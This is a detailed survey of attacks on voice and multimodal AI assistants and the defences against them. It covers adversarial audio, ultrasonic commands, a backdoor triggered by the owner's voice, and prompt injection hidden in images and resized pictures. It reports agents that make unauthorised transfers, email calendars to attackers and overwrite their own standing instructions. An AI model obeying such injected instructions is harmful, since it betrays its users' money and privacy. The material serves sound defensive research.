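The attack also worked on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Mistral, where 41–65% of attempts at tool misuse succeeded. These figures probably overstate the risk to other commercial assistants, because the researchers submitted only files that had already worked on an open model, and the commercial models were versions of those open models or closely related to them. They sent every file digitally, so the study doesn't show whether the attack would work if the audio were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

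They then tried five defences. The AUC in the table measures how well a detector separates hostile files from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the model's prompt | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours |
| Asking the model to review its own reply | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
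| Hiding parts of the sound and comparing the outputs | Equal error rate of 21–36% |
| Resampling, filtering or otherwise distorting the sound and comparing the outputs | AUC below 0.6 |
| Inspecting the model's attention | Caught 93% of attacks |

Inspecting the model's attention worked best because AudioHijack depends on shifting it. An attacker who knows about the detector can shift the attention less. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points and cut the detection rate to 69%. Precision, the share of flagged files that were hostile, fell from 98% to 90%. If the test contained equal numbers of hostile and clean files, false alarms rose from about 2% of clean files to about 8%. Inspecting attention also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

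### Noise played in the room

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested attacks over the air. They computed two- or four-second noises that made Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". They too used the model's parameters. Every attempt succeeded when they fed the noises to the model digitally.

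For the physical test, the researchers played a noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. The attack never worked at first. They then recomputed the noise while simulating time shifts, background noise and missing frequency bands, and all ten of the model's responses contained the target phrase. Telling the model to ignore background noise did not stop the attack. But the ten responses came from repeated runs of the model, so they are weak evidence of how well the attack would work in other rooms or on other phones.

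The model received this noise with no voice in it, and the attack counted as successful if the model produced a phrase, whether or not a payment followed. The paper acknowledges that the tests left out wake-word detection and payment passwords. A speaker check might well reject noise that contains no voice. But if the assistant checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word, an attacker could wait until Marta had said it and then play the noise.

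A second attack mixes noise with the user's speech so that the assistant misunderstands it. In the digital test, it raised the word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar loudness. It also worked through the air in some examples. Marta would pass the speaker check if her voice remained recognisable, but the assistant might not understand her request.

Sadasivan and colleagues then processed the "Hey Qwen" noise in ways they had not prepared it for. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

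| Processing | Digital original | Recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25–75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Compression with EnCodec, a neural codec | 0–50% | 0% |

Resampling seems to defend effectively against noise from a loudspeaker with little computation, but only if the attacker doesn't expect it. Time shifts also defeated the noise until the researchers designed it to withstand them. They warn that an attacker could prepare for the other defences in the same way.

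### Attacks that survive cleaning

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes CodecAttack, an attack that survives compression. Codecs save space by discarding details that listeners hardly notice, and ordinary perturbations consist largely of such details. CodecAttack instead alters a neural codec's internal representation of the sound, so its changes fall mostly within what codecs keep. About 88% of the energy it adds lies below 4,000 hertz, compared with 70% for an ordinary perturbation.

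CodecAttack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after moderate-quality compression with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. The success rate of an ordinary perturbation prepared for the same compression never exceeded 26%. CodecAttack succeeded up to 100% of the time on MP3, for which it had not been prepared. Its success rate on AAC, another common format, ranged from nearly 0% to 84%, depending on the model and whether the attacker hid the command in speech or music. The main tests did not include compression with EnCodec, the best defence in Sadasivan and colleagues' study.

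The attack needs the target model's parameters, and a perturbation computed for one of the three models tested didn't work on the other two. In every scenario, fewer than half the attempts on Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded at the lowest Opus quality. In one comparison, the perturbation had about a quarter as much power as the speech, so a listener might notice poor sound quality, although the words stayed intelligible.

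Roh and colleagues' tests were entirely digital and did not include a speaker check. In one scenario, the attacker phones a bank's voice agent with an altered recording of a routine request. A speaker check on the call would receive the altered recording, so an attacker who wanted access to a particular customer's account would also have to imitate that customer's voice.

Diffusion-based purification cleans the sound more thoroughly. It first buries the perturbation in random noise,

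xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where x is the recording, ε is the noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. A neural network trained on ordinary recordings then removes the noise step by step. If it works, the result sounds like the original speech without the attacker's changes. A smaller a erases more of the perturbation but also more of the speech, which the network then has to guess.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) traces diffusion purification from DiffPure, which cleans images, to AudioPure, which cleans sound. It also describes a variant that denoises the recording without first adding noise. This gives better sound quality but takes longer and requires a large collection of adversarial audio. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), most existing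 diffusion defences apply the same amount of cleaning to every input. Newer methods adjust the amount for each recording, which should reduce damage to clean speech. These two papers cover speaker verification and deepfake detection, so they do not show how well purification protects an audio language model from injected commands.

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) studies jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an account from the researchers' university, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, reports average attack success of 76–82% on Qwen2-Audio and 89–93% on LLaMA-Omni. The models refused the same requests when they received them as text or clean speech. The defence in *SPIRIT* uses a cleaned copy of the sound to correct the values the language model computes internally.

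SPIRIT finds the neurons whose values change most when someone adds a perturbation to the audio. For each new recording, it computes those neurons' values for a denoised copy and substitutes them while the model processes the original, a technique called activation patching. Most of the model still works from the full-quality sound, and no retraining is needed.

Patching 5–20% of the neurons in Qwen2-Audio's language model blocked nearly 99% of the attacks. The model's usefulness score on ordinary conversations was 6.80–6.83, compared with 6.77 without a defence. Simply giving the model denoised sound lowered the score to 6.28. Patching takes about three times the computing time, which could be a problem for an assistant that has to answer within a second.

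The 99% figure comes from a check for phrases such as "Sure" at the start of a reply, and the MBZUAI researchers acknowledge that this check counts some garbled answers as safe. The figure also measures protection against requests that a model should refuse. "Send 200 euros to Ana" is not such a request, so testing whether SPIRIT stops injected commands would require an experiment that counts unauthorised transfers. The attacker in these tests knew the model, but the researchers do not describe an attacker who also optimised the perturbation against the patch.

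### A second voice beneath the user's own

An attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters if the model follows commands from a second voice. *Piggybacking on Perception* tests commands that overlap with the user's speech. The researchers disguised these commands in ten ways, such as speeding them up, translating them into another language or making them resemble background noise. They also began the commands with wording that made them look like a new task or a system notice.

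In a simulated environment with more than 50 tools, 11 agents followed the hidden command in an average of 49% of trials. Gemini-3-pro-preview followed it most often, in 69.10%, and gemini-2.5-flash-lite least often, in 26.95%. The lower rate may reflect lower ability rather than better security, because gemini-2.5-flash-lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for gemini-3-pro-preview. Models that understand speech better also seem to understand more of the commands hidden in it.

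Another language model helped judge the outcomes, which could introduce errors. The researchers also mixed the sounds digitally for this benchmark, so its 82% average for simulated ultrasound is a poor guide to what a real microphone would pick up.

In separate tests with real playback from half a metre away, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it stood at a right angle. Commands in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 individual tests at distances of two to five metres. In a trial with 20 volunteers and a Doubao AI smartphone, inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed them. The trial used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. In one demonstration, the phone shared its live location with the attacker.

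A speaker check on this mixture would receive mostly Marta's voice. It might accept the audio because her voice dominates the embedding, or reject it because the second voice disturbs the embedding. The researchers didn't measure which would happen. They object that passing users are difficult to enrol and that speaker verification can be spoofed, often depends on a fixed phrase, copes poorly with noise and adds delay.

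The last two objections also apply to their own defence, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which uses speaker embeddings without a voiceprint. CADV separates the audio into two tracks, one for the dominant speaker and one for any sound underneath. If the second track is loud enough, CADV compares the speaker embeddings of the two tracks. If they appear to come from different people, it transcribes the second track and blocks the request when the transcript contains meaningful words.

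| Disguise of the hidden command | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ultrasound | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Faster speech | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Average of all ten disguises | 49.4% | 13.9% |

CADV reduced attack success more than warnings in the prompt did, but it also blocks innocent requests when other people are talking. The false alarm rate was 0–1.5% in a station, in street traffic, on a bus and in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. An assistant could ask for confirmation instead of blocking, but in a meeting it would then interrupt about one request in three.

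A voiceprint might reduce this problem for a device with one owner. The assistant could keep the track that matches Marta and ignore the rest, without treating every colleague as an attacker. Neither this version nor CADV would reliably stop an attacker who plays the hidden command in a clone of Marta's voice, because both tracks would seem to come from her. The researchers list recorded and cloned voices as weaknesses and leave testing them to future work.

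### Commands outside human hearing

A microphone should produce a signal proportional to the sound pressure S. Real microphones also add small terms in the higher powers of S:

output = k₁S + k₂S² + …

If the incoming sound contains tones at 20,000 and 19,000 hertz, the squared term in the microphone's response contains a tone at their difference, 1,000 hertz, which is in the range of speech. An attacker can shape sound near or above the upper limit of human hearing so that these differences add up to a spoken sentence. The sentence first appears inside the microphone, so people in the room don't hear it.

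Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, made this work with ordinary loudspeakers. Earlier methods often needed special equipment or distorted long sentences. The researchers measured how typical microphones distort such sound and corrected for the distortion in advance. Their method doesn't need the target model's parameters and can in principle deliver any speech, including instructions hidden in a video that Marta plays on her laptop.

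In tests with jailbreaks, the attack's best result on a commercial model was 94% of harmful requests answered without a refusal. Among models that process audio directly, the rate was 98% for GLM-4-Voice and 58% for Qwen-Omni. These rates depend partly on the jailbreak's wording, so word errors are a better measure of how well the sound itself got through. A speech recogniser got only 2–4% of words wrong, even with street noise or restaurant conversation in the background. An ordinary command such as "send 200 euros to Ana" should get through at least as easily as a jailbreak, since it doesn't need to overcome a refusal.

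The attack barely weakened with distance. With Grok-4 as the target, the success rate was 78% at one metre and 76% at four. It fell to 70% when the loudspeaker stood at a right angle to the microphone, and ranged from 68% to 78% across three recording devices. In a listening test, 32 adults tried to distinguish background sound containing a hidden command from the same sound without one. They were right 47.5–52.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The youngest participant was 21, so the test doesn't show whether children, who can usually hear higher frequencies than adults, would notice the commands.

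A speaker check could help here because the microphone turns the hidden signal into ordinary speech with a recognisable voice. If the check covers the whole command, it should reject a stranger's voice but might accept a clone of Marta's voice. It would miss the hidden command if it covered only the wake word. Ling and colleagues did not test a speaker check or a cloned voice.

Software often can't detect the attack from the recording. One of the three devices kept traces of the original high-frequency sound, but the other two filtered them out after the microphone had produced the false speech. A more dependable defence has to act before the sound reaches the microphone.

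*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes a 3D-printed cover that does this without power or software. Three small cavities absorb sound between 16,000 and 40,000 hertz, which includes the range that *Sirens' Whisper* uses. Because the false speech comes mainly from the squared term, halving the ultrasound's strength cuts the false speech to a quarter. A coiled channel distorts sound between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz to disrupt audible adversarial perturbations. The opaque resin also blocks commands sent by laser.

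In tests on nine phones and smart speakers, the cover stopped every attempt at three inaudible attacks from the longest ranges reported for them, about 4 to 20 metres. From half a metre, where the stronger signal makes the test harder, it stopped at least 93%. It also stopped more than 97% of attempts at five audible adversarial attacks from 10 centimetres away. These five attacks date from 2018 to 2024 and target conventional speech recognition, so the result may not apply to newer attacks on audio language models. The laser test measured only whether light passed through the cover, and none did.

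The devices still recognised all the ordinary commands in the test, but Ning and colleagues measured word recognition, not speaker recognition. Because the cover changes part of the speech range, Marta should probably enrol her voice with it in place. The cover may also interfere with features that rely on ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. The researchers ran most tests in a quiet laboratory, though the cover also worked in loud noise and when the user moved. They left attackers who adapt, for example by switching frequencies, to future work. The cover cannot stop AudioHijack or other attacks in a digital file, because the file doesn't pass through the microphone.

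### A recogniser that responds to the owner's voice

In an attack from October 2026, Marta's own voice triggers the malicious behaviour. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in speech recognisers that changes the transcript whenever a chosen person speaks. The attacker, such as an insider or a dishonest supplier, needs access to the model while somebody is adapting it. After that, the attacker doesn't have to play any sound or be near the victim.

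The speaker check receives Marta's live, unaltered voice and correctly accepts her. A spoofing countermeasure should accept her too. But the recogniser turns "what's the weather?" into a transcript that also includes a request for a bank transfer. The language model receives only this text, so it cannot detect that Marta didn't say the extra words.

A speech recogniser should produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, but its internal data still contain information about the voice. The researchers first trained the recogniser to distinguish speakers, which made that information easier to use. They then trained it on altered transcripts of the target's speech and correct transcripts of other people's. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench, for whom they used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. They tested the trained recogniser on real recordings from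 other sessions.

In the simplest version, the recogniser replaced whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. This worked on 90.2% of her recordings with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet, another recogniser. The false positive rates for other speakers were 1.7% and 0%, respectively. Results for Whisper-medium varied considerably between training runs. According to Antipov's (2026) news report on the study, *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»*, success with that model fell to about 50–68% for some of the other voices tested.

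Another version added or removed the word "not", so "don't send the money" could become "send the money". The most dangerous version appended an instruction to transfer $5,000, and this instruction appeared in up to 96.9% of the target's transcripts. Krčo and colleagues passed the transcripts to agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

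A careful operator might notice that something was wrong with the recogniser. Whisper-medium's word error rate on FLEURS, a public speech collection, rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Parakeet's rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%, which an operator could easily overlook. Two audio language models with the same kind of backdoor, both versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, produced the attacker's phrase for 19% and 26% of FLEURS recordings, although none of the recordings were of the target.

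Most earlier backdoors in speech models respond to an added sound. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used everyday sounds as triggers and reached almost 100% success after poisoning 5% of the training samples. A filter that keeps only speech can remove some of these triggers, but when the trigger is Marta's voice, the filter cannot remove it without also removing her command.

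Krčo and colleagues evaluated two defences. The first, training the recogniser further on clean recordings, removed the backdoor. Antipov reports that the backdoor then activated on at most 2.3% of recordings with Whisper-medium, but that Qwen2.5-Omni kept much more of the malicious behaviour. A bank that runs its own recogniser could do this training before using it, but a customer of a hosted service would have to rely on the supplier.

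The second defence anonymised the voice before it reached the recogniser. This made the backdoor activate less often, because less of the target's voice remained to trigger it. Marta's phone could do this after checking her natural voice. But an attacker who prepared for the anonymiser got past it, which is plausible because anonymised speech usually retains some traces of the speaker.

A third option, which the study did not test, is to transcribe the same recording with a second recogniser from an unrelated supplier. An extra sentence about $5,000 would then appear in only one transcript, unless the attacker had tampered with both.

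## Images and documents that bypass the voice check

Suppose somebody sends Marta a picture of a concert poster. She opens it on her phone and says "summarise this picture". A line of small print at the top of the poster contains an instruction for the assistant to email her calendar to a stranger. The speaker check scores her speech x against her voiceprint and correctly accepts her.

The image does not affect the verifier's score. It goes to the language model, whose reply M(x, I) depends on both the speech x and the image I. Even a perfect verifier would not block the image, because Marta really is speaking and the verifier has to accept her. A check for live speech would accept her too.

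The assistant also needs to judge whether it may act on instructions in the poster. Wang and colleagues use the term "instruction authority" for whether content from a given source may influence what the agent decides or does. They apply the term to sound, but it fits pictures equally well. The assistant has to read the small print to summarise the poster, but that does not authorise it to follow instructions printed there.

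### How a picture can carry an instruction

The simplest method is to write the instruction in the picture as ordinary text. The attacker does not need access to the model, but the model must be able to read text in images.

An attacker can also change many pixels slightly so that the model responds as if it had received an instruction, even though the picture shows no words. This is the visual equivalent of an adversarial perturbation in audio. Computing these changes normally requires the parameters of the target model or a similar one.

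Other attacks exploit resizing. Many systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and some of the original pixels affect the result more than others. A simple method keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. An attacker who sets those pixels, about 6% of the original, controls the entire small picture, while a user looking at the large one may notice nothing.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, were the first to demonstrate such injection with both images and sounds. They perturbed images and sounds to attack two open chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT, whose parameters they had. Some perturbations made the chatbot output a chosen text, such as a phishing message. Others made it state in its first reply that it would follow a certain instruction. Because a chatbot receives its earlier replies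 as context, it then followed that instruction for the rest of the conversation. One image made LLaVA mention cows while still discussing what the image showed.

The paper gives examples but no success rates, and its perturbations had no size limit. Plain written instructions failed on both chatbots, but on recent commercial models readable text is a stronger attack than perturbations.

### Readable text against current models

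*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 73–100% for 12 wordings placed in photographs. However, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repeat-After-Me* that the models in that test had no competing request from a user. Marta's assistant has one, so the attack works only if the assistant follows the instruction on the poster instead of that request or as well as it.

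Chen and colleagues tested the harder case with 100 questions about scanned documents, adding one line of text at the top of each document. The line asked the model to begin its reply with words the attacker had chosen, which the model could do while still answering the user. Another language model rewrote the line after each failure, for up to 1,600 queries per document. The attacker saw only the target model's replies.

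An attack counted as successful if the model revealed a private detail that its system prompt told it to protect, or made exactly the tool call the attacker wanted. The last two columns show the results when the attacker prepared the line on a different model, or on a different document and question.

| Model | Private detail revealed | Exact tool call | Tool call, line prepared on Claude Opus 4.7 | Tool call, line prepared on another document |
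|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | – | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 39% | 56% |

The last two columns are closer to Marta's situation, since a stranger who sends her a poster may not know which model she uses or what she will ask, although a request like "Summarise this picture" is easy to guess. She might also spot the line. When the researchers reduced its contrast until it almost blended into the page, the attack's success rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but stayed at 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

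Images can also strengthen a text attack. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in a public chat where the attacker could send both messages and images. Text alone succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model and 32% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised these rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. The agent overwrote a file of standing instructions that it loads each time it starts, so the damage could outlast the conversation. The researchers also got a real OpenClaw agent to download and run a malicious script.

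### Why models obey pages less often than text

*Render Before Reading* (2026) found that models were 2 to 300 times less likely to act on an instruction written in an image than on the same instruction given as text. The paper uses this difference as a defence by having the system convert untrusted documents into images before the model reads them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found that the protection gained by giving a model page images instead of text varies greatly. They hid commands in 191 documents and gave them to six models in both forms. When the command was to append a marker to the answer, GPT-5-nano followed it 78% of the time with text and 0% with images, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed it 94% of the time with text and 47% with images. But Qwen3-VL-8B still followed 78% of the commands in page images that told it to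 replace its answer altogether. Letting an attacker try eight wordings instead of one largely closed the gap between text and images for appending and formatting commands on Qwen and Gemini, but not on GPT-5-nano.

Trouble reading the images doesn't explain the difference. Gemini could transcribe more than 90% of the appending and formatting commands in the images, but it carried out only 38% and 58% of them, respectively, in the same test. When the user gave it permission to follow the instructions on the page, it carried out all of them. A request such as "fill in this form the way it asks" might therefore remove much of the protection.

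Commands that suit the user's request are also more dangerous. On Qwen, a command that repeated the user's question succeeded 18 to 30 percentage points more often than a generic one.

### Hidden pixels and shrunken pictures

Perturbed pixels have been much less effective against commercial models. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best of several earlier methods succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-5, 42% on Gemini 2.5 and never on Claude 4.5. The test was lenient, since the model only had to describe the picture roughly as it would describe the attacker's text. Chen and colleagues tried three methods that compute perturbations on open models. Two never worked on any of the six targets. The third, CoTTA, revealed private details at most 1% of the time and produced the right tool call at most 10%. A tool call has to be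 correct to the last character, and a perturbation computed on one model rarely controls another that precisely.

Resizing attacks have worked on a deployed voice assistant. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a picture that looked harmless but revealed an instruction when Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, shrank it. The instruction made the assistant email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant did not ask for confirmation because the default configuration of a connected service approved every tool call. The security company also demonstrated resizing attacks on Gemini's web interface and on Google Assistant on an Android phone. It had to work out each system's resizing method beforehand, and it gives no success rates.

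In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured a related attack that hides the instruction in textures such as leaves or fabric. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the instruction from the shrunken picture but not from the 512 × 512 pixel original. Across four commercial models, the attack succeeded 59% of the time at 64 × 64 pixels, 18% at 128 × 128 and 6% at 336 × 336. Few assistants are likely to shrink a picture as far as 64 × 64.

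A model that reports an instruction also doesn't necessarily obey it. When Zhao and colleagues gave the pictures to two web-browsing agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, about 4% of runs led to a harmful action, compared with about 2% for the comparison pictures. This doesn't show that resizing attacks are harmless in general, since Trail of Bits tailored its pictures to one resizing method at a time. Attackers can also adjust each picture according to the model's replies. Zeeshan and Satti (2025) did this in *Chameleon* and reported 84.5% success, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures.

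### Sound and image together

If Marta asks about a video, the attacker can use the soundtrack as well as the picture. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) inserted a wrong answer into video clips through a spoken sentence, on-screen text or both. The table shows how often the models gave that answer when asked about the sound.

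| Model | Speech only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 35% | 46% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 3% | 6% |

When the speech and the text named different wrong answers, Qwen gave the spoken answer 21% of the time and the written answer 27% of the time. On questions about the picture, adding speech to the text did not make the attack more effective against Gemini 3.7 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

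These attacks changed answers but did not trigger tool calls. In the test closest to an action, Qwen chose a task for a robot from a spoken instruction and two camera images, but no robot moved. When the recording contained both the real instruction and a competing one, Qwen chose the attacker's task in 25% of 200 trials. Adding matching text to one of the images raised this to 70%.

### Cleaning the image

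Chen and colleagues measured several simple defences against their tool-call attack. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
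| Adding a filtered transcript of the image | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered transcript plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The attacker had prepared every image against the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about a defence would probably do better.

Blurring the whole picture helped most with GPT-5.5, which also had trouble with small or faint injected text. But any distortion strong enough to make the attacker's words illegible may do the same to the document Marta wants summarised. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that adding noise to images stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but reduced accuracy on clean images from 52% to 39%. With a larger version of the model, noise raised the success rate of video attacks from 16% to 28%.

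Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it, is better suited to perturbed pixels than to readable text. The reconstruction can leave out small changes that don't belong in a natural picture, but it should restore the words on a poster. Resizing is also a poor precaution, since it may reveal an instruction that the attacker hid so that resizing would expose it. Zhao and colleagues tried resampling, smoothing, compression and random masking against their attack, and its success rate stayed at 67–69%, compared with 68% without a defence.

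A more selective approach removes only the instruction. *ARGUS* (2025) includes, for comparison, a defence that uses an image-editing model to do this, which works only if the editor can distinguish an instruction from the rest of the text. Hong and colleagues instead trained the assistant's model. They gave a frozen copy of it each picture with the instruction blanked out, and trained the model to respond to the full picture as the copy did to the blanked one. After training, no image attack in the test succeeded, and the smaller model's accuracy on attacked images was 54%, up from 43% without a defence. But the attacks always used a block of black text on white at one side of the picture, and nobody adapted them to the defence.

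### Reading out the text for a filter

A system can extract the words from a picture and pass them through a filter for written prompt injection. In Chen and colleagues' test, this alone left GPT-5.5 with a 38% attack success rate, partly because the model still received the original image alongside the filtered transcript. Marking an unfiltered transcript as untrusted worked better on all three models, which suggests that the label mattered more than the filter.

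Giving the model a transcript *instead* of the picture can make an attack more likely to succeed. When Liu and colleagues tried this on Qwen with the appending and formatting commands, the model followed the commands in 42% of the transcripts, despite recognition errors, but in only 1% of the page images. Extraction had turned the attacker's words into text, the form in which Qwen follows commands most readily.

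A text filter also cannot detect instructions encoded in perturbed pixels, because they contain no text, and it misses a resizing attack if it scans the image before the system shrinks it. Instructions that fit the topic are the hardest to filter. "Pay the balance to the account below" is normal on an invoice, and the wording doesn't show whether the account belongs to the supplier or a thief.

### Checking whether the inputs agree

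Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, look for conflict between the user's words and the picture. Their detector, FlowGuard, runs the model on the words alone, on the picture alone with a neutral request to describe it, and on both together. Each run gives probabilities for the first piece of the reply. One of FlowGuard's four measures is the agreement between the separate runs,

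R = 1 − JSD(P_t ‖ P_v),

where P_t and P_v are the probabilities from the words and from the picture. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The other measures compare the separate runs with the combined one. FlowGuard learns which combinations are normal from harmless examples and flags the rest.

It cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from over 90% to below 15% and reduced usefulness by less than 3%. Those attacks were jailbreaks, so the result may not carry over to Marta's poster. The request "Summarise this picture" barely specifies what the picture should contain, so an instruction in the picture has little to contradict. An instruction that let the model start a normal summary and act afterwards might also leave the first piece of the reply unchanged.

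Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be high in "cooperative" attacks as well as in harmless inputs. This is a serious weakness against combined attacks, because Chen and Ghadiyaram's attacks on Qwen worked best when the speech and text agreed. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents another difficulty, a perturbed image that changes how the model interprets both the picture and the user's text. *DefenSee* (2025) combines a consistency check with text extracted from the image, but an instruction that suits the request could still get past both.

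Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard is a narrower check that compares a picture with smaller copies of itself and rejects it if words appear in the small copies but not in the large one. It reduced attack success from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% after the attacker adapted once. It rejected none of 110 clean pictures. It needs ten views of each picture, which could delay a spoken reply, and it isn't designed to catch text that is legible at every size. Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking pictures at all, or showing users exactly what the model receives. Marta could check such a preview on her phone, but not on a speaker without a screen.

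### Blurring or masking faces

If the poster shows the band, blurring or covering their faces before the picture leaves Marta's phone makes them harder to recognise. This desensitisation is meant to protect the band members, who may never have agreed to let her assistant's provider process their faces. Their clothes or their names in the caption may still identify them.

Masking faces leaves the small print at the top of the poster untouched. It would remove an instruction only if the text overlapped a face, though it might disrupt a perturbation that depended on the masked pixels.

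## Deciding what an accepted voice may command

The small print on Marta's poster does harm only if the assistant treats the print as a request it may carry out. The voice check can't determine this, so the assistant needs a separate rule for what to allow.

### From a judgement about the voice to a decision

In the two-step scheme of Wang, Kang and colleagues, the assistant estimates the source of a sound and its intended addressee, and a policy then allows or refuses the operation. A security failure occurs when the policy allows an operation it would have refused given the true source and addressee. A cloned voice causes a wrong estimate of the source, and overheard speech causes a wrong estimate of the addressee.

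This scheme is harder to apply to an instruction inside a video. Marta did ask for a summary of the video. If the system applies her identity to everything that follows, both estimates are correct for her request, so there is no failure under the definition even when the assistant emails her calendar to a stranger. To catch this, the system has to identify the video as the source of the spoken instruction to send the email.

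The opposite error is rejecting a permitted request. This isn't a security failure under the definition, but it is the main drawback of a strict policy.

### Listening to the right person

*Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can restrict themselves to one speaker. Its benchmark, SH-Bench, has 200 test recordings of a main speaker with a bystander in the background. Volunteers recorded half of them, and the researchers mixed the other half from meeting recordings. Models answered multiple-choice questions about both people, first without restrictions and then after being told to listen only to the main speaker. In the second case, the correct answer to any question about the bystander was "I don't know".

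| Model | Bystander questions correct, no restriction | Bystander questions declined, as instructed | Main-speaker questions correct under the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 59.2% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 67.4% | 31.4% | 96.3% |
| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 15.3% | 87.0% | 32.9% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 54.7% | 31.5% | 93.7% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, trained for the task | 81.0% | 96.1% | 94.3% |

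Llama-Omni 2 declined most questions about the bystander, but it also got most questions about the main speaker wrong. Gemini's 59.2% may overstate its performance, since some bystanders were probably too quiet for it to understand. The instruction included a description of the main speaker, and without that description Gemini's figure fell to 45.6%. A home assistant wouldn't have such a description, although a voiceprint might serve the same purpose.

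Training on 3,768 similar mixtures made a large difference, but only for recordings with one main speaker. SH-Bench measures answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would carry out a bystander's command.

Newer models still misjudge whether anyone is talking to them. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) stopped scripted conversations before anyone had addressed the assistant. In the English tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway 21.5% of the time, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting 28.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48.2%.

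### Keeping one person's information from another

On a shared device, a woman may mention a medical appointment in the morning, and her nephew may ask the assistant about it in the evening. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 7,107 utterances in English and Chinese, across three tasks of differing difficulty. The table shows accuracy in English. Guessing would score about 50% on the second and third tasks.

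| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-Audio | Kimi-Audio after training | Text model told who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a secret from everyone, as asked | 81% | 73% | 88% | 97% |
| Tell it only to the person who shared it | 76% | 50% | 84% | 88% |
| Do the same without being asked | 66% | 50% | 78% | 85% |

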